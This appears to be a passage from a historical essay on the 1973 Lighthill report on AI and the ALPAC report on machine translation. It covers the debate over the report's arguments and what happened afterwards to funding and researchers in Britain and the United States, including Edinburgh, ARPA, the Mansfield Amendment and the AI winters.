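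Researchers had particular hopes for theorem proving. Logicians had described procedures that, given enough time, will find a proof of any provable statement in a standard system of logic, and in the 1950s and early 1960s researchers expected to run these procedures on computers. By 1972 the people most involved were stressing that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out any gain from a faster machine.

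Lighthill thought chess was a good test because large computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular victory and had put considerable resources into it. After twenty-five years, the best programs played like English county club players, and masters beat them easily. The programs looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula that people had devised from their own knowledge of the game. Lighthill thought the results mainly measured how good those people were.

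Machines with cameras and mechanical hands had done worst. They needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, and their builders were struggling to give them the level of coordination that an octopus can learn.

Lighthill praised some of the work. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from mass spectrometer readings, worked well because its makers had studied the chemistry in great detail. Computer models had helped psychologists discard theories that could not be made to work. AI researchers had also written programming languages that many other people found invaluable. Lighthill concluded from the successes and failures that programs did well when programmers built in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, and that general-purpose programs always disappointed.

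This was a fair description of the programs of 1972, and few of his critics disputed it. His comparison with industry was weaker, because it set a solved problem against unsolved ones that were much harder. John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, pointed out in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that an automatic landing system has radio signals that give its exact position and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Nobody would use AI for that. But a machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid the cows and potholes would need AI, and so would a self-driving car. McCarthy admitted that AI was not nearly ready for such problems.

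McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misunderstood computer chess. The first chess programmers had assumed, as Lighthill did, that the formula for scoring positions mattered most. Experiments then showed that programs usually lost because they had never examined the right line of play. Newer programs often had simpler formulas and better ways of choosing which lines to examine. McCarthy considered this a discovery about problem solving that researchers had made by doing the kind of work Lighthill thought pointless.

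### Winograd's table of blocks

Lighthill discussed at length a thesis by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Winograd had written a program, SHRDLU, that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out instructions to stack and move blocks, and queried those that were impossible or ambiguous. It also answered questions about where the blocks were and where they had been. Several researchers told Lighthill that they would have shared his pessimism about AI as a unified field until this thesis appeared, less than two years before his survey.

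Lighthill called Winograd's thesis a pleasure to read, unlike most of the AI literature. He accepted that the program was a robot in his sense and had succeeded to an extent that builders of mechanical hands had never dreamed of. But he warned against generalizing from one success. Winograd had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. The program could settle ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about what was on the table because there was so little on it. In a larger world, the combinatorial explosion would defeat this method. Lighthill thought the work's lasting value lay in what it suggested about how people understand language, which put it in category C.

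Sutherland objected that Winograd could not have written his program without ten years of category B research, including PLANNER, a programming language developed mainly by Carl Hewitt. He suspected that Lighthill was crediting category C with what category B had achieved.

Lighthill was right about Winograd's technique. Seventeen years later, Martin Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a British research funding board, reviewed the survey's judgments one by one in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990). He found no evidence that robot builders had been able to use Winograd's work or that anyone could apply the technique to a broad domain. But Sutherland had the stronger argument about Lighthill's categories. Lighthill defined robots by their lack of practical use and expected any that proved useful to move eventually into category A or C. Category B was bound to have a poor record because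 its successes would be counted in the other categories.

### Basic research or a pernicious label

Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic". Its aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, regardless of whether brains use them or whether they are the cheapest way to do a job. He also gave a scientific reason for building robots with eyes and hands. A person who types a description of a scene into a computer has already done most of the work of seeing. When researchers connected a camera instead, they found that shadows produce lines that are not edges, and that some edges produce no line. A program therefore cannot find all the lines first and work out the objects afterwards. It has to use information about solid objects to decide where to look again for missing lines.

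Michie's version of the same idea was "intelligence theory". He wrote that a robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel, and that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft engineering with the study of bird flight. The example was well chosen for Lighthill, an expert on fluids. Michie conceded that intelligence theory, AI's equivalent of aerodynamics, was still primitive. He wanted researchers to choose their own problems, and the Council to judge them by whether they advanced the art of programming.

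McCarthy's reply was the most radical. He wrote that Lighthill's three categories left out the main subject of AI research, the structure of information and of problem solving, so most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". He argued that these structures depend more on the problem than on who is solving it. For example, any chess player has to look ahead, whether with neurons or transistors.

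These replies show that category B could have an aim of its own, so Lighthill's argument fails as he stated it. Whether the Council should pay for that aim is a separate question, and the critics answered it mostly by pointing to results. Sutherland said that almost all the important new concepts had come from category B, because engineers under pressure to deliver had no time to think about general problems. Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, disputed this history. He said that programs had been backing out of dead ends to try something else long before AI researchers named the technique. Sutherland had also described a recent insight, that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning. Needham had come across this point sixteen years earlier, in work on language and computers, and it was not new even then. He credited AI researchers with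 packaging such ideas well.

Needham added that people were wrong to conclude from machine translation's failure as a technology that it had also failed intellectually. Its researchers had studied several of the problems that AI researchers now claimed as their own. ALPAC had made much the same distinction when it recommended computational linguistics as a science.

McCarthy partly agreed with Needham's side. He wrote that AI's practical contributions had been significant but mostly peripheral to its central ideas, and that other people might have produced many of them without AI in mind, although in fact they had not. The contributions were therefore poor evidence that the central research was succeeding.

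Needham also thought "artificial intelligence" was a rather pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities. He thought it would be disastrous for the Council to decide that AI was bad and penalise good projects that carried the name, and a waste of money to decide it was good and give it privileged access to funds. This is probably the most useful advice in the volume for someone deciding on grants, because they can follow it without judging the whole field.

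Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague and by now his rival at Edinburgh, welcomed Lighthill's questions. He valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and he suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects that would benefit. He shared Lighthill's attitude to robots and to Michie's kind of engineering, but he also wrote that he sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic AI, so Bushell's description of him as firmly on Lighthill's side is only partly right. He thought that reading an aunt's handwriting and following one voice at a party both required the same general skill of applying wide knowledge very quickly, and that AI should include research on it. He criticised Lighthill for caring more about the brain's hardware than about its software.

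The defenders of basic AI in the volume answered Lighthill's case against it well, but they disagreed about the quality of British research. Sutherland, who wanted the Council to support basic AI, said that Britain had little first-class work in the field and that much of its research was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. He wanted the Council to send good young people to America, bring some Americans over, buy a machine that could run American programs, and support any really able individual for five to seven years. Michie wanted the same machine but rejected the criticism of British work, and referred readers to a more favourable assessment by Nilsson.

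### The mirage at the Royal Institution

In June 1973 Lighthill argued his case before an invited audience at the Royal Institution in London. The BBC filmed the debate for *Controversy*, a series it staged with the Royal Institution from 1971 to 1975. Cole (2017) calls it novel for a science programme, because it showed scientists disagreeing face to face and answering to an audience. The BBC titled the programme *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. The other speakers were Michie, McCarthy and Michie's former colleague Richard Gregory.

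In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) planned to say that Lighthill had not even recognised the study of intellectual mechanisms as a proposition to refute. He also planned to quote a Soviet scientist's remark that chess is the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, and to ask whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants. In answer to the remark about childbirth, he suggested that psychoanalysing the decision to have a hydrodynamicist analyse AI might be more fruitful.

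The notes also list legitimate complaints about AI, and Lighthill could have accepted much of what McCarthy wrote there. McCarthy thought the public could fairly object that too many researchers were satisfied when a computer did something no machine had done before, and did not design experiments to learn why it worked. In his review he called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. He also wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence would be more guarded in what they expected from them. He rated AI's progress as faster than that of most social sciences and slower than that of many physical sciences.

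McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, describes an exchange that did not reach viewers. By his account, he argued that twenty-five years was not long for AI, because physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. He says he was "completely floored" when Lighthill, one of the world's leading experts on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence.

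McCarthy had told the story more mildly in a letter to the BBC's producer about six months after the debate, writing only that Lighthill had called hydrodynamics "to some extent played out" (McCarthy, 1974). The BBC had cut that remark but kept McCarthy's reply to it, that he did not identify AI with his own career. He mentioned this as a minor grumble and said the editing was otherwise fair. The letter is probably the better guide to what Lighthill said, since by 1990 McCarthy got even the year of the debate wrong.

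In both versions, Lighthill was also pessimistic about his own subject. This makes it less likely that he was especially prejudiced against AI. It also means that his readiness to give up on a line of research was weak evidence that the research was hopeless. McCarthy wanted viewers to discount Lighthill's pessimism for this reason. Other researchers kept working on turbulence and, according to McCarthy, made considerable advances.

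### What the Council wanted to hear

Agar draws on Lighthill's papers to explain his attitude. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research stayed close to practical problems. In the early 1950s he delayed a paper on jet noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. From 1959 he directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. He told applied mathematicians that a successful school needed at least some members in close contact with places where people used its work. By his own definition, category B had no such contact. This outlook made him likely to approve of automation and brain research, which had to answer to engineers and biologists, and to distrust category B, the work in between.

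Lighthill's view of Edinburgh may still have been unfair by his own standard. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, described Michie as favouring large projects with possible industrial uses. Michie had also helped launch a company that sold software for POP-2, a programming language from his department. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew of this or disregarded it.

Flowers, the Council's chairman, wrote to Lighthill about the commission in September 1971. Bushell describes the Council's preliminary guidance as quite strong and connects it with worries about the cost of American computers. By March 1972 Lighthill was reporting back to Flowers. For his inquiries, he spoke with people outside the Edinburgh department who knew it. One of them, the physicist A. H. Cook, was about to leave Edinburgh for a professorship at Lighthill's university, and Agar suspects that Cook spoke particularly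 frankly.

Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their views. McCarthy, Nilsson and Marvin Minsky of MIT were listed at the front of the survey only because Lighthill had read their work. Lighthill had also visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robot. The published version left out all his comments on particular British projects, so Michie could not tell whether the criticism of robot building applied to Edinburgh, which made it hard to answer.

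The Council's guidance does not explain the survey's contents very well, because Lighthill had already held the underlying view for twenty years. If the Council wanted a sceptical report, choosing him was enough. In 1972 a panel of computer professionals had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, and the Council published that report too. The panel did not help its case by grouping several subjects under machine intelligence because none seemed to require the study of human thought. Longuet-Higgins remarked that analytical chemistry would also qualify by this test.

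### How the forecasts turned out

Lighthill looked twenty-five years ahead, to about 1997, and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. His most general forecast, which he attributed to most students of the subject, was that it was unrealistic to expect anyone to develop, in the twentieth century, a highly general system that could learn and could handle a large body of knowledge. He contrasted this with the much bolder forecasts in letters he had received. He was right and his correspondents were wrong, since general-purpose systems that learn from very large bodies of text did not arrive until the 2020s.

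His judgments about particular tasks proved less accurate, though several seemed right for a long time. The table compares some of them with the situation in 1990 (mostly as Lam described it) and at the end of the century.

| Lighthill in 1972 | Position in 1990 | Position in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting is completely out of reach | Machines verified signatures and read clearly written Japanese characters | Post offices and banks used machines to read handwritten addresses and cheques |
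| Only tiny spoken vocabularies are feasible | Prototypes took measured dictation with about 2,000 words | Shops sold software for continuous dictation |
| Commercially valuable machine translation looks unlikely | Several systems were on sale, and people edited their output | Anyone with a web browser could get a rough translation free |
| Chess programs play at county club level | The best programs could beat some grandmasters | IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
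| The 1970s are too early for programs that write their own teaching material | No such program was in practical use | Still none in general use |

The way these successes came about gave Lighthill's view some support. Deep Blue relied on special hardware, enormous speed and a scoring formula that people had tuned, much as he had described chess programs in 1972. Systran, the translation system that the European Commission used, depended on ever larger dictionaries and owed little to AI as most people understood it. It also made predictable mistakes, such as once translating "satellite channel" into French as *Manche de satellite*, using the French name for the English Channel.

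The main commercial success of the 1980s was expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Lighthill did not foresee these products, but his rule about narrow knowledge predicted their success. The largest that Lam described, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, had between 20,000 and 30,000 rules for choosing the components of a customer's computer and took nearly ten years to develop. Lighthill also named factory assembly as one of the most promising uses of automation, and by 1990 factories were using machines that followed instructions, with little intelligence, to weld and paint.

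Lighthill wrongly expected psychologists and biologists to gain most from the exchange of ideas between brain science and computing. By the late 1980s, computer scientists were instead borrowing from biology to build neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Lam noted that neural networks still had narrow uses, and did not predict how far they would develop.

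Lighthill also forecast that AI would split up as each part drew closer to the people who used it. The applications did become specialised, but the field did not dissolve. Lam thought Lighthill had been least right on this point, but judged the survey right more often than wrong. McCarthy objected that Lam had adopted Lighthill's categories, and with them an interest in short-term engineering, and so had left out the science, including new forms of logic for drawing conclusions that later information may overturn. McCarthy thought human-level performance in every domain might take between 5 and 500 years.

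Lighthill also expected category B to lose prestige as its failures continued, and then to lose funding. Unlike his technical forecasts, this was something the council he was writing for could bring about in Britain. He knew this, since he remarked on the council's influence over the field's future there. Lam thought that research was under way in too many countries for one British survey to have made its own technical forecasts come true. But he believed that the survey had strongly influenced the British scientific establishment, especially the great majority who had not read it. He had seen a strong opinion have the same effect on his funding board. When members could not judge a proposal, they sat in silence, like a jury he had served on in the same period, and were grateful to anyone who took a position.

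## What happened to the money

Haigh's Communications of the ACM article on the 1970s follows the usual view that American funding for machine translation collapsed after ALPAC, and many writers blame Lighthill for a similar collapse in British AI. Checking either claim requires comparing funding before and after the review, which the available figures only partly allow. ALPAC's yearly figures for machine translation funding stop in June 1965, two months before the committee delivered its findings. For AI in the 1970s, the main institutional histories describe what funders did but give few figures.

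### Machine translation up to 1965

The National Academy of Sciences report put the government's spending on machine translation research from 1953 on at $19,806,696. The Department of Defense paid $11.9 million, including $9.6 million through the Air Force. The NSF paid $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. Each sponsor decided for itself what counted as machine translation.

Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation actually received $12 million or $13 million. He subtracts the cost of three conferences, ALPAC's own costs, the money for a research group in Cambridge, England, and $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's work on language at the University of Pennsylvania, which even people at the time did not consider directly related to machine translation. That leaves a little over $18 million. He also suspects that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's money went on developing computer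 equipment, and subtracting all of that would bring the total to just under $12 million. This last deduction is by far the largest, and it is also the least certain because ALPAC's report did not name the recipients of the Air Force's money.

The table shows funding in thousands of dollars for the last five fiscal years, each ending on 30 June. ALPAC listed the NSF and CIA grants by date, so the table puts each in the fiscal year when the agency awarded it. The CIA's last payment has no date, but it covered work up to March 1963, so it appears under fiscal 1963. The table leaves out transfers between agencies.

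| Fiscal year | Air Force | Army and Navy | NSF | CIA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 275 | 700 | 439 | 2,341 |
| 1962 | 561 | 185 | 1,060 | 438 | 2,244 |
| 1963 | 600 | 305 | 1,212 | 250 | 2,367 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 380 | 1,707 | 0 | 4,132 |
| 1965 | 680 | 325 | 538 | 0 | 1,543 |

Spending fell by 63 percent between 1964 and 1965, before ALPAC had shared its conclusions. The real drop was probably smaller. The NSF awarded three-quarters of its 1964 money in June, the last month of the fiscal year, so most of that money paid for work done in 1965. The Air Force spent $2 million in 1964, more than three times what it spent in the year before or the year after, and that figure may include a large equipment purchase. Spending in 1965 was about a third below the average for 1961 to 1963.

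The committee met throughout that year, and the agencies may have held back new money while they waited for its advice. But the Air Force, which wanted translations to read, had already cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, two years before the committee first met. The CIA, which also wanted translations, stopped paying for Georgetown's project in 1963. The NSF, which funded science, was increasing its grants, and by 1963 it supplied half the money. So the practical users had begun to lose interest on their own, although the Air Force's figure for 1964 shows that they had not given up.

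### Projects that ended and projects that lasted

Several well-known projects had also closed before the report came out. Hutchins lists the University of Washington and University of Michigan projects, which ended in 1962, and Harvard's, which ended in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised by name, had received nothing since 1963. The MIT project moved to the University of Chicago rather than closing. Its NSF grants ended in January 1964, but in May 1965 the NSF gave $294,000 to Victor Yngve, who had led the project at MIT and was now at Chicago.

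Two other projects lasted for years after the report. Harry Josselson's group at Wayne State University, which had received $244,000 from the NSF in June 1965, continued its work until 1972. Winfred Lehmann and Rolf Stachowitz kept their project at the University of Texas running until 1975, and it restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

ALPAC therefore explains the lack of replacement projects much better than the end of existing ones, since it did not end the early projects or stop all the later ones. Hutchins says that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and an official verdict like this gave any agency an easy reason to refuse a new proposal. Without spending figures for the years after 1965, nobody can say how much money the field lost as a result. The agencies might have refused new proposals anyway, because they had already paid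 for ten years of work without getting a translation they could use unedited.

The committee also recommended funding computational linguistics. Pierce's request for $2.5 to $3 million a year was ambitious, since the NSF had never awarded more than $1.7 million in a year for everything on ALPAC's list. Hutchins describes the request but mentions no NSF programme of that size. If there was none, the government followed only the advice that saved money, as some of the Academy's reviewers had feared.

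### Edinburgh after the Lighthill report

The SRC commissioned Lighthill's survey and paid for most British AI research, so the link between the review and funding should be clearer in Britain. Jim Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the result was a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the British academic establishment, which lasted for a decade. He gives no grant totals, but his account of staff and projects shows roughly what happened.

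The Council had doubts before it commissioned the survey. Howe says it asked for the survey because it had heard about the quarrels at Edinburgh. Haigh goes further, saying it wanted a justification for withdrawing its money from Michie's laboratory. On either account, some of the funding would probably have been lost without Lighthill, at least at Edinburgh. Researchers elsewhere who had no part in the quarrels had better reason to blame the survey.

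Edinburgh continued its AI research after a university committee under the physicist Norman Feather recommended doing so in 1974. The university combined most of the research in a single department and gave Michie a small separate unit. The new department also taught undergraduates, which its predecessors had never done. It offered its first course in 1974–75 and its first joint degree, with linguistics, by 1982. Teaching probably made the department less dependent on the Council, because a university needs lecturers whether or not they win grants.

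Howe lists the department's main research over the next decade as automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation. He doesn't include robotics, even though by 1973 an Edinburgh robot called Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts. The omission looks like Lighthill's influence on what the Council would fund, since he had criticized robotics most harshly, but Michie, who cared most about robots, had also left the department.

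By 1983 the department had four academic staff. The survey had a smaller effect than that number suggests, because the reorganisation had moved Michie out, Longuet-Higgins had chosen to leave for Sussex, and two theorists had gone to Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979.

The official view changed in 1982. That October, Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research. Agar found that they recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The same month, John Kingman, who by then chaired the research council, wrote to Lighthill about AI. Lighthill replied that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. His claim was reasonable for the research, since the department had produced Edinburgh Prolog, an influential programming language. But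 the department was not flourishing financially, since it had four academic staff.

Much more money came through the Alvey Programme, which the British government launched in 1983 to support advanced information technology. Japan had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer project, and according to Haigh's later Communications of the ACM article, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Western governments feared that Japan would take over computing as it had taken over the manufacture of televisions and motorcycles. Edinburgh Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese project, according to Howe, so the research that survived in Edinburgh when funding was scarce indirectly helped to bring funding back.

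Edinburgh's AI department used Alvey and related funding to grow from four academic staff to fifteen. It returned to robotics and worked on expert systems, mathematical reasoning and language. In 1984 it helped set up a centre for speech technology, and Alvey provided major funding for it over five years. A separate institute, which advised companies on using AI, employed about twenty technical staff and had a turnover of almost £1 million a year.

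This happened because expert systems were beginning to do useful work and the government feared a foreign rival. Nobody had to show that Lighthill had been wrong. The programme paid for joint projects between universities and companies, which is close to the kind of research Lighthill had preferred.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Several historians say that Lighthill's survey also damaged AI in the United States. American researchers had a different funder, ARPA, and Congress had passed a law limiting military research at about the same time. Haigh says that this law stopped ARPA from funding research without a direct link to military needs, and dates it to 1973, the year the SRC published the survey. If Haigh were right, the effects of the survey and the law would be very hard to separate.

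The law was older, however, and it covered the whole Department of Defense. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, dated 19 November 1969, barred the department from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". People call it the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. According to Physics Today, he complained that the department planned to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, compared with $277 million for the NSF. He did not think university scientists should depend so heavily on the military.

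The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked how the department had applied the rule. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, from June 1970, shows that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Only 220 of the 434 had received money for fiscal 1970, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the research funds available. The auditors noted that the total loss would be larger, since the services would probably have kept funding many of these projects.

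Nobody had defined "direct and apparent", and reviewers disagreed about what it meant. The Navy rejected five of 200 general physics projects in its first two rounds of review, but 47 in its final decision. It also dropped a fourteen-year study of preventing tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors did not stay in the service for long.

ARPA disqualified none of its projects. It planned to spend nearly $9.6 million on a programme to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, and it kept the programme even though the auditors thought the work might belong with the NSF. ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 to push the agency towards research of military importance. For them, the new law mainly meant writing down each project's military relevance.

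Congress soon weakened the rule. Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*, from January 1971, quotes the new wording, under which a project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. Mansfield said this was worse than having no amendment at all, because it let the Defense Department decide for itself. *Public Law 91-441*, dated 7 October 1970, applied the same test to research that military contractors chose themselves and charged to the government.

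The strict rule covered one year's money, and Congress had already relaxed it when the SRC approached Lighthill in 1971, so it cannot have directly caused a fall in ARPA's AI spending in 1973 or 1974. Its indirect effect may have been greater, because officials sometimes did more than the law required. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* describes the department stopping some projects that used money from earlier years, which the rule did not cover. An official who remembered that year might well have preferred research with an obvious military use long after the law had changed.

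### Lighthill's influence on ARPA

ARPA's AI money was concentrated in a few laboratories, so a change in their funding matters more than the law's effect on military research in general. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, finds that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", but demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. *AI evolution*, in Technology's Stories, instead says that ARPA "sobered up and began to cut AI funding" at the start of the decade because researchers had not produced the thinking machines they had promised.

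The National Research Council's history has no yearly figures for ARPA's AI spending in the 1970s, but it does include two relevant sums. In the 1960s, MIT's Project MAC, a large ARPA computing programme, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or roughly $770,000. In 1971 ARPA committed nearly four times that amount, $3 million a year for five years, to research on understanding speech. ARPA was therefore probably not giving up on AI at the start of the decade.

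According to the same history, Lighthill's survey did affect ARPA a little later. It raised questions in Washington, and the Department of Defense set up a panel, which included leading AI researchers, to assess ARPA's programme. The panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and its findings reached George Heilmeier, a senior defence research official who later became ARPA's director. According to the sociologist James Fleck, on whom the National Research Council relies here, money then moved from robotics towards research with a definite military mission. The Stanford Research Institute, which had committed itself heavily to robots, suffered most.

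The American AI researcher Saul Amarel disagreed, saying the survey "didn't affect this country". The National Research Council records his opinion in a note without deciding between him and Fleck. It also says that its chapter on AI relies mostly on published accounts and interviews, with little from the funders' own records. Amarel's view has some support from the timing, since the Stanford Research Institute's best-known robot project, Shakey, ended in 1972, before the survey was public.

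SAILDART (1975), an archive of computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory, contains a message to John McCarthy about ARPA's first reactions to a funding request. The laboratory had asked for considerably more than ARPA had available. Headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, McCarthy's subject, because it thought understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". It also wanted a more definite plan from "Terry", presumably Terry Winograd. The writer thought the new direction of the computer vision work would help.

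This is only one message, but it fits the pressure for military relevance much better than it fits Lighthill's argument that category B had failed as a bridge. Nobody at ARPA seems to have cared about that argument. Alan Blue, an administrator in ARPA's computing office, also attributed the change to Washington. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes an interview in which he recalled that the office's objective had changed while he was there, along with the political and budget climate.

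Lighthill's survey probably gave American officials another argument for something they already wanted to do, and it may have sped up the move away from robots. There is very little evidence that it set off a general collapse in American AI funding, and the evidence that such a collapse happened at all is weak.

### Whether there was a winter in the 1970s

Haigh argues in the earlier of his two Communications of the ACM articles that the first AI winter, which many accounts date from 1974 to 1980, never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members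 belonged to SIGART.

Other evidence supports this. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979. Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books, and found that mentions of artificial intelligence grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. Mentions had levelled off for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories describe as a golden age.

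SIGART membership is a poor measure of funding, though, because anyone interested in AI could join, with or without a grant, and a student or a programmer in industry counted as much as the head of an MIT laboratory. Haigh accepts that any slowdown at ARPA would have hurt the few laboratories that had been given large contracts informally. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why their bad years are remembered as a winter for the whole field.

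Inflation may explain part of the disagreement. American consumer prices rose by almost half between 1973 and 1978, so a grant that stayed the same in dollars bought about a third less. A laboratory director could truthfully remember a hard decade even if ARPA's payments hardly changed. More people may also have been competing for the money, since SIGART's membership had nearly tripled.

Haigh's argument is stronger if "winter" means that the field shrank. But the older account is closer to the truth in Britain, where one council controlled most of the money and researchers had few other places to apply.

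### The fall of the late 1980s

Hardly anyone disputes the next fall in funding, which followed a much larger boom. In 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. The programme was to produce a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. The 1988 figure is almost fourteen times what the government spent on machine translation in all the years up to 1965, without adjusting for inflation.

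Private investors and large companies also put money into AI. Startups sold expert systems, software for building them, and expensive computers designed to run LISP, a programming language popular in AI. In 1984, while the boom was still growing, Drew McDermott of Yale told a panel at the national AI conference that if expectations stayed so high, the military programme might collapse, the startups might fail, large companies might lose interest and researchers might rename their projects to get money. He said some people called this possibility the "AI winter".

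Commercial AI failed largely because its products cost too much to maintain. Companies bought expert systems to reduce their need for specialists, then had to hire other specialists to maintain the rules. In 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose systems were the industry's favourite success story, employed 59 technical staff to do this, which few companies could afford. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems became good enough to replace the special LISP computers, and the market for LISP computers collapsed.

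DARPA also retreated from AI. It gave up the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM article on the 1980s. The Reagan administration's budget cuts contributed to the retreat. The first drop in DARPA's funding for basic AI research was small, from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, and total federal spending on AI was still rising. Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for basic AI research along with other computing, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year.

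This fall started without an official review. Customers stopped buying, and DARPA's managers could see that their contractors were missing well-publicised targets. Computer science as a whole was doing well at the time. Federal spending on computer science research rose from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council. American researchers who no longer wanted to call a project artificial intelligence could therefore apply for money under another heading, which had been much harder for Michie's group in 1973. The fall also did not happen everywhere. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea both rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

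## What happened to the researchers and their lines of work

Machine translation researchers changed the name of their subject twenty years before American AI researchers did. Their professional society was founded in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, so its name already distinguished the two subjects two years before ALPAC first met. By 1968, ALPAC had recommended computational linguistics as a science and found no practical case for machine translation. That year the members shortened the name to the Association for Computational Linguistics, keeping the subject that might still attract grants.

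### Reputations

Machine translation's bad reputation lasted much longer than the first refusals. In 1984, eighteen years after the report, Margaret King introduced a conference panel on whether another ALPAC might be coming. According to Hutchins, people were still repeating the field's "failure" as fact in 1996.

The verdict also grew harsher as people retold it. Hutchins (2005) writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that ALPAC found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation. The committee actually estimated that edited machine translation cost slightly less than an agency's own translators and about two-thirds more than the cheapest outside service. Hutchins is a historian sympathetic to the field, so referees who had never read the report probably thought its verdict was even harsher.

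British officials were still wary of the term "artificial intelligence" ten years after Lighthill. In a 1990 reply to Lam, Donald Michie wrote that the organisers of the Alvey Programme deliberately avoided it and coined "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. This suited some researchers, since a planning project could pass as operations research and logic programming needed no mention of AI. Machine learning was harder to disguise, and Michie says that private companies had to rescue it by selling programs that worked out rules from records of an expert's decisions. One German firm used the method to build a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens. Michie was not neutral, because he worked on machine learning himself, but a new label clearly helps only the people whose work fits it.

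### Edinburgh's two reorganisations

Edinburgh had reorganised its AI research once before Lighthill was asked for his review. According to Howe, when Richard Gregory left in 1970, the university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and made each research group a separate department. Bernard Meltzer's group, which worked on automated reasoning, joined them.

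The professors went on quarrelling. In Archives of IT's *Alan Bundy Full Interview Transcript* (2020), Alan Bundy, who joined Meltzer's group as a junior researcher in 1971, recalls "riotous" general meetings. Other departments had grievances too. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, mentions the publicity AI attracted and says that colleagues with heavy teaching loads were resentful because the AI staff mostly did research.

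While Norman Feather's committee was deliberating, a rumour spread that it would divide the groups among existing departments such as psychology and engineering. The research staff and the doctoral students each petitioned the committee to keep them together. Bundy, who helped organise the petitions, says they persuaded the committee that the problem was the leadership. The committee eventually kept most of the groups together in a new department headed by Meltzer. When Meltzer remarked that the department's first general meeting had been boring, Bundy agreed and said he was relieved.

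Lighthill took some of the credit in his 1982 letter to the research council's chairman, writing that the atmosphere after his report had allowed the university to get on with its main AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He added that Michie had just accepted early retirement and suggested that the chairman ask the university's principal to confirm the story.

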